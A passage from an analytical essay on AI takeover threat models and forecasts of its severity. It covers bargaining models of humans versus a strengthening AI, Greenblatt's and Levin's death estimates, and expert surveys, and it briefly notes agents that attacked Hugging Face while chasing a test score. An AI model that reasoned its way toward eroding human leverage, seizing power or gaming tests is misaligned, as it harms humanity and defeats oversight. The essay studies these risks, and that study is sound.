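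Salib and Goldstein mention a historical case that supports this fear of being next. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took all the property of those it convicted. Lenders couldn't recover loans to imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

But a society can keep property safe for most of its members while dispossessing an easily identified group. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings in the United States fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million, mostly under laws that divided up tribal land and opened much of it to settlers. This didn't make other Americans' farms noticeably less secure. AI systems might similarly decide that property rights protect only AIs. Because AIs and people are easy to tell apart, such a decision wouldn't necessarily threaten any AI.

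*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein and proposes that each AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that no one should be able to take them away. It argues that AI systems would stay loyal to this arrangement after getting their rights, partly because the rules would protect them from one another. That gives AI systems a good reason to want some law, but a weaker reason to want one that includes people, unless removing people from it would harm the AI systems. It might harm them if they had lent people money or owned shares in the same companies as people, or if they couldn't agree on who would get people's property.

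### Powell's commitment problem

War wastes resources, so there is usually a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fight anyway. He considers two sides whose relative strength is about to change. To keep the strong side from attacking while it can, the weak side has to promise it a good share of future benefits. But once the weak side has become strong, it will want to break that promise. The strong side foresees this and attacks now.

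We can apply this to people and an AI that is becoming stronger, with purely illustrative numbers. Suppose the two sides divide one unit of benefits in every period, and a war decides forever who gets everything. People would win a war now with a chance of 0.6, a war costs each side 0.1 per period, and a benefit one period later counts for 0.9 as much. Fighting now is then worth

(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 5

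out of a possible total of 10. Now suppose that if people wait one period, their chance of winning drops to 0.05. The AI could then get (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 8.5 by fighting, so it would never leave people more than 1.5. Even if people got everything in the current period, peace would be worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35

Peace is worth less to people than the 5 they would get by attacking, so they attack. If their chance of winning fell only to 0.58, the AI could get 3.2 by fighting and might leave them up to 6.8. Peace could then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.12 to them, which is more than 5, so it can hold.

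Salib and Goldstein say the rights they propose avoid this trap because trade creates new wealth. The example partly supports them. If trade with people increased the total by at least 26.5% in every period, and a war would end that trade, peace could be worth 5 even after the sudden drop. But people would have to receive everything beyond what the AI could get by fighting, and the AI would be in a strong position to refuse. People's work would also have to remain that valuable to a much more capable AI.

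Payments can themselves change the balance of power. Powell argues that the same problem arises when countries bargain over something that affects their future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Computing power is similar, because an AI can use the chips it earns to become stronger. According to Monteiro and Debs, very large and rapid economic shifts between states are extremely rare. Shifts between people and AI might be much more common, since a new model can replace an old one within months.

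### A share that shrinks without a war

Slow growth in AI therefore makes war easier to avoid, but it may not protect the human share. Suppose people's chance of winning a war starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.02 every period, while everything else stays the same. The AI can keep the peace by giving people 68% of the benefits in the first period and reducing that share by two percentage points each period. At every step, people expect exactly as much from continued peace as from war. After 25 periods, their chance of winning is 10%, which is too low to make fighting worthwhile, so the AI can stop giving them any of the benefits without starting a war.

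People accept a peaceful decline because they discount the future heavily. If a benefit one period later counted for 0.99 as much instead of 0.9, fighting at the start would be worth 50 out of 100. Peace would be worth at most about 33, even if people got everything until their chance of winning reached zero and the best possible deal after that, so they would have good reason to attack early. The decline therefore stays peaceful only if leaders care much more about the next few years than about their descendants, or don't see where the trend is going. Leaders who care about the distant future might start a terrible war to avoid the decline, unless they find a way to slow the AI down or bind it to its promises.

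The table shows which shares both sides would prefer to a war if the balance of power stopped changing at a given point. Each side still loses 0.1 by going to war.

| People's chance of winning | Least that people would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 0% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, people can't win, but they could still get up to 10%, because the AI would lose that much in a war. If it would lose only 0.1%, it would have reason to leave them at most 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest ways to keep the AI's losses from an attack high, such as a shutdown system that works only some of the time or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips. People need such chips less than AI does, so this threat would be more credible than a threat to burn their own crops.

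This is the model's strongest support for a lasting partial disempowerment. People don't have to stay equal to AI, but they must remain able to hurt it. A permanent balance seems possible but hard to maintain. Every new generation of AI would have a reason to look for an easy way to remove the threat, and it would need to succeed only once. Gradual disempowerment could also weaken people's ability to carry out the threat.

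### A large share and a tiny one

A lasting deal could leave people with a substantial share of the world's resources or a tiny one. If people kept 20%, along with the power to defend it and a say in major decisions, they would have lost a lot but could still shape their own future. If they kept 0.01% and could never get more, they might still live very well. In an economy a million times larger than today's, that share would be a hundred times what the world produces now. But AI systems would decide almost everything else, and people might have no way to protect even that share if the systems stopped respecting it or lost whatever slight concern for people they had.

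Many people would be glad to live in the second world. It would still probably be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, because humanity would have permanently lost nearly all of its potential, but it would not necessarily be doom in Cappelen and his co-authors' sense. Some AI safety researchers care mostly about the resources of the wider universe, and to them losing those resources peacefully is about as bad as a violent takeover. Others find the word "catastrophe" misleading for a future in which everyone is richer than today.

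The disagreement affects forecasts of severity. Two people could expect the same future, with secure human property and AI in charge of nearly everything. One would count it as a total outcome and the other as a partial loss, or even a success for Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

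## Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in an AI takeover and the two-peaked reply

People and AI systems might never reach a deal like the one Salib and Goldstein propose, and misaligned AI might take power instead. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that if this happened, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about 50% of people would die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but they split the question into parts that we can examine separately.

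Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gain power through trades in which they mostly keep their side of the bargain. He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counts some fates as death even though the person lives on in some form, such as being forcibly changed into someone very different.

Unless people later regained control, every takeover of this kind would be a total outcome, even if nobody died. The estimate is therefore about how deadly a total outcome would be, not how often AI disasters would stay partial.

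### Three ways to die

AI systems that wanted as many resources as possible might build factories so fast that they boiled the oceans or destroyed the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. But a very weak reason could be enough, because moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce the resources the AI could ever reach by less than a billionth.

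He gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and roughly a 15% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, might be racing other AI systems, or might never get around to such a minor goal. The chance that people are safe from this cause is then

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

That leaves 28%, which Greenblatt lowers to 25% because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly. This 25% chance that most people die this way includes a 15% chance of extinction.

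AI systems might kill people to take or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that they kill everyone.

Training data includes a lot about people, so an AI could end up with strange goals about them, including a wish to kill them. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that this causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

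Greenblatt doesn't show how he combined these figures, but treating the causes as independent gives totals close to his. The last column gives the average share of people each cause kills when it doesn't kill everyone. Where the cause is an AI's wish to kill, we assume that "many deaths" short of extinction means 70% of people, the share his figures for industrial expansion imply.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed otherwise |
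|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| Killing to win | 5% | 21% |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 36% |

Average deaths are then 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.36, or about 50%. Greenblatt's totals of about 25% for extinction and 35% for deaths without extinction give about the same average.

In an earlier comment, Greenblatt gave a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. That leaves a 60% chance that at least half survive, so an average of 50% doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die.

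In the discussion below his notes, Greenblatt raised his estimates to about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills most people and about a 25% chance that it causes something like extinction. With these figures, the same calculation gives a 32% chance of extinction and an average death toll of 57% of people.

### Whether AI would care slightly

The estimate depends most on the 85%, for which Greenblatt gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems might care a little about people for their own sake, which he later put at 35%. The second is that somebody else might reward AI systems for keeping people alive, which he put at 75% if the systems take such offers seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. The reward might come from an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or from a party it can never meet, if each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do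 (acausal trade).

If only the AI's own concern counted, the chance that industrial expansion kills most people would rise from 25% to about 63%. Much of the estimate's optimism therefore comes from trade with beings nobody has observed. In a comment on Redwood Research's copy of the notes, a reader put the chance that AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at only 10% to 15%. That would bring the chance of mass death from expansion to about 80%.

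Nate Soares had argued for a bleaker view two years earlier in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI that was truly indifferent to people, he wrote, would use the energy in living things as well as the sun's, and the Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the sun. The AI would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

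Greenblatt agrees with Soares that a wholly indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, so they disagree mainly about how likely indifference is. In his reply to the 2025 notes, Soares argued that a weak concern for people would probably become distorted, so that the AI would prefer something other than the people who exist now. He thought the idea of aliens paying for human survival was too specific to deserve a high probability. He also thought most versions of it involved a step that people would call death, such as storing copies of their minds.

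In the comments on Soares's essay, Christiano defended the idea that AI might care slightly about humans by comparing AI with people. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on animals, the environment and even treating fictional characters well. He saw no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that AI wouldn't care at all.

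A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI could prefer a world with people in it, other things being equal, and still never give up a billionth of the reachable universe for them, since that might be an entire galaxy. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, one that makes an AI willing to spend a tiny fixed share of whatever it has.

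Both kinds exist in humans, but nobody knows which kind training would produce in AI. To save people alive today, the fixed share would also have to be spent on keeping them alive. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on an improved replacement for humanity would care slightly in some sense, but everyone alive today could still die.

### Weaker systems, and more of them

Gradual progress and competing systems could make a takeover deadlier. If capability grows without jumps, the first AI able to take over may be barely able to do it. Such an AI would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage or a new rival AI, while an overwhelmingly powerful one might disarm people without killing many. Greenblatt therefore expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of people.

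He also expects mass death to be more likely if there are many rogue systems, because at least one of them might benefit from a pandemic, for example. Extra systems add less to this risk if a common cause has put them all in the same position.

In the comments on Soares's essay, Christiano called conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A single AI that controls everything loses almost nothing by waiting a few days for people to reach shelter. But if several are fighting, the one that expands a few days faster may get a much larger share, so each has a strong reason not to wait.

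One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the number of systems hardly mattered. The commenter argued that any AI that still has reason to fear people would gain from killing them and, unlike the leader of a human coup, doesn't need people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that killing people early can provoke a stronger response, while an AI that gains power slowly may have no need to kill them by the end. He also asked how much more killing 90% of people would help than killing 30%. His reply is convincing for an AI that people still trust, but less so once people have discovered the plot and are fighting back.

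These effects weaken the case that rivalry would reduce the harm. Suppose rivalry cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 12% but raises the average share of people killed in one from 50% to 80%. Expected deaths then fall only from 10% of humanity to 9.6%, not counting deaths in failed attempts.

### Levin's two peaks

John-Clark Levin (2026) replied in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that deaths would probably be either few or nearly universal. His figures cover all futures with superintelligent AI, including those without a takeover.

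| Share of people the AI kills | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 63% |
| 1% to 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a tiny fraction kept as if in a zoo | 29% |

One reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Levin thinks they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough to choose a less lethal route to power, yet not enough to avoid killing billions by accident. Levin probably underestimates how often a winner stops killing once the other side can no longer fight. Conquered peoples have often survived without weapons or political power, although an AI would also have to prevent the survivors from building a rival to it.

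Levin also argues that defences limit damage until they fail, and then damage rises very quickly. In a pandemic, deaths can jump more than tenfold when hospitals are full and medicine factories close. In a genocide, massacres may follow once the victims' army has lost. This is a good reason to expect sudden jumps in deaths, but not necessarily jumps that kill everyone. A disease that kills 0.5% of people with good care and 20 times as many without it would still kill only 10% without care.

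He then calls "halfway extermination" a narrow target, because only a few combinations of power and intention would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, states had enough nuclear weapons to destroy tens of thousands of city centres, and a superintelligence might be able to kill humanity many times over. But an AI's ability to kill is weak evidence of how many people it would choose to kill, since nuclear-armed states have had enormous destructive power for decades without using most of it.

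Levin's last reason is that a rogue AI may be irrational. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this description well, because those agents were trying to get a better test score, although they were wrong about how to do it.

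### Airliners and other disasters

Levin compares this to airliner accidents. He says that most kill nobody, that roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and that few kill an intermediate share. He cites no data for this.

Six major passenger crashes from 2024 and 2025 mostly support him. The Voepass crash in Brazil, the American Airlines collision over Washington and the Angara Airlines crash in Russia killed everyone on the airliners. The Jeju Air crash in South Korea killed 179 of the 181 people on board, and the Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 241 of 242. Only the Azerbaijan Airlines crash in Kazakhstan fell in the middle, killing 38 of 67. The sample is small, and it leaves out accidents that killed nobody.

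An average can be the same whether a distribution has one peak or two. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 26 serious airline accidents from 1983 to 2000 and found that 1,524 of the 2,739 people on board, or about 56%, had survived. The average would be similar if half the accidents killed everyone and the rest killed no one, or if every accident killed about half the people on board. Greenblatt's average of 50% likewise doesn't show how many peaks there are.

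A better objection to the comparison is that everyone in an airliner hits the ground at the same moment. People in a war or an epidemic are in different places and can respond as it spreads, which is one reason the sizes of past wars form a continuum. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. The Holocaust killed about two thirds of Europe's Jews, even though the killers intended to kill them all.

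These cases show that mass killing can stop partway. But Allied armies ended the Holocaust from outside, and no outside army would be left after a successful AI takeover. Levin's upper peak is therefore more plausible for completed takeovers than for other AI disasters.

### Where the 89% comes from

Levin says that his figures imply about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. We get this number if takeovers are exactly the futures in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

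(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

This leaves out any takeover that kills hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points in the top row were such takeovers, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70%. If 29 were, it would fall to 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. So the two men may disagree less about deaths than it appears from the headline numbers, and more about whether AI could take power without killing many people.

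The top row also covers a wide range of disasters. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so a disaster that killed 50 million would be in the same row as one that killed nobody. Few wars in history would fall outside that row if they killed the same number of people today. Levin's forecast has two peaks when deaths are measured as shares of humanity, but the top row could still contain terrible disasters across a continuous range of sizes.

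### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

In 2023, Christiano published separate guesses for death and loss of control. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of those 20 percentage points to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in those ten years at 46%.

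Christiano's 46% chance of a ruined future is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. Futures in which most people die make up 20 of the 46 percentage points, so most people survive in more than half of the ruined futures. Mass death without a takeover, which Greenblatt's estimate doesn't cover, accounts for 9 of those 20 points. Christiano warned that he might say 33% for the total one day and 66% the next.

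The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about two sizes of disaster. Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The median estimates of the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

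Dividing the chance of the larger disaster by the chance of the smaller one gives a rough measure of how two-peaked a forecast is. In the invented example near the start, the result was 17% for the continuum of severity and 71% for the two-peaked distribution. The figures in Greenblatt's row come from his earlier comment and are conditional on a takeover.

| Forecast | Smaller disaster | Larger disaster | Larger as a share of smaller |
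|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% die: 2.13% | Extinction: 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2022 | At least 10% die: 12% | Extinction: 3% | 25% |
| Greenblatt, given takeover | More than 50% die: 40% | More than 99% die: 20% | 50% |
| Levin | More than 1% die: 37% | Extinction or nearly: 29% | 78% |

The different thresholds don't explain Levin's high share. He starts from a much smaller disaster than the others, which should make his share lower. The tournament's answers are clearly closer to a continuum, but a ratio of two medians may not match any single forecaster's view. The answers also date from 2022, before ChatGPT, so they don't reflect the AI systems or incidents of 2026.

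### Newer surveys

More recent surveys are larger but less useful for separating catastrophe from extinction. According to Globaia, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024, published the results in 2026, and found that the typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 10%, twice as high as a year earlier. The survey set no date for the outcome. AI Impacts' usual question also combines extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so a respondent who expected everyone to live comfortably under AI rule could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

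In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks late in 2025. Over three rounds, they saw one another's reasoning and could change their answers. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies added no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, with a range of about 17% to 26%. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and the experts as a group could be wrong by much more.

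In the published averages, the experts put substantial probability on both the middle levels and the top one. This is weaker evidence for a continuum than it first appears, because the average would be spread across several levels even if each expert were certain of one level and they disagreed about which.

The top level is also broad. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, it starts at one million deaths and includes threats to all of humanity, so it covers death tolls from one million to about eight billion. A disaster can also qualify by causing a financial loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did about $125 billion of damage, so a comparable AI disaster would reach the top level because of its cost.

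Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, from July 2026, described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". Some experts may have been thinking of economic damage or the collapse of democracy, though readers could easily take the figure as a forecast of millions of deaths. The 24 risks also overlap, so we can't add them up to get a total. For example, a cyberattack made possible by a rushed product launch could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition.

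These surveys give some support for taking very large AI disasters seriously, but they don't show whether the worst disasters would leave survivors. To find out what experts expect, researchers would have to ask each one for the chances of more than a million deaths, more than 100 million deaths and the death of everyone, and ask separately about permanent loss of control. They would also need to publish the individual answers, because the average could be the same whether every expert expects a continuum or some are optimists and the rest expect extinction.
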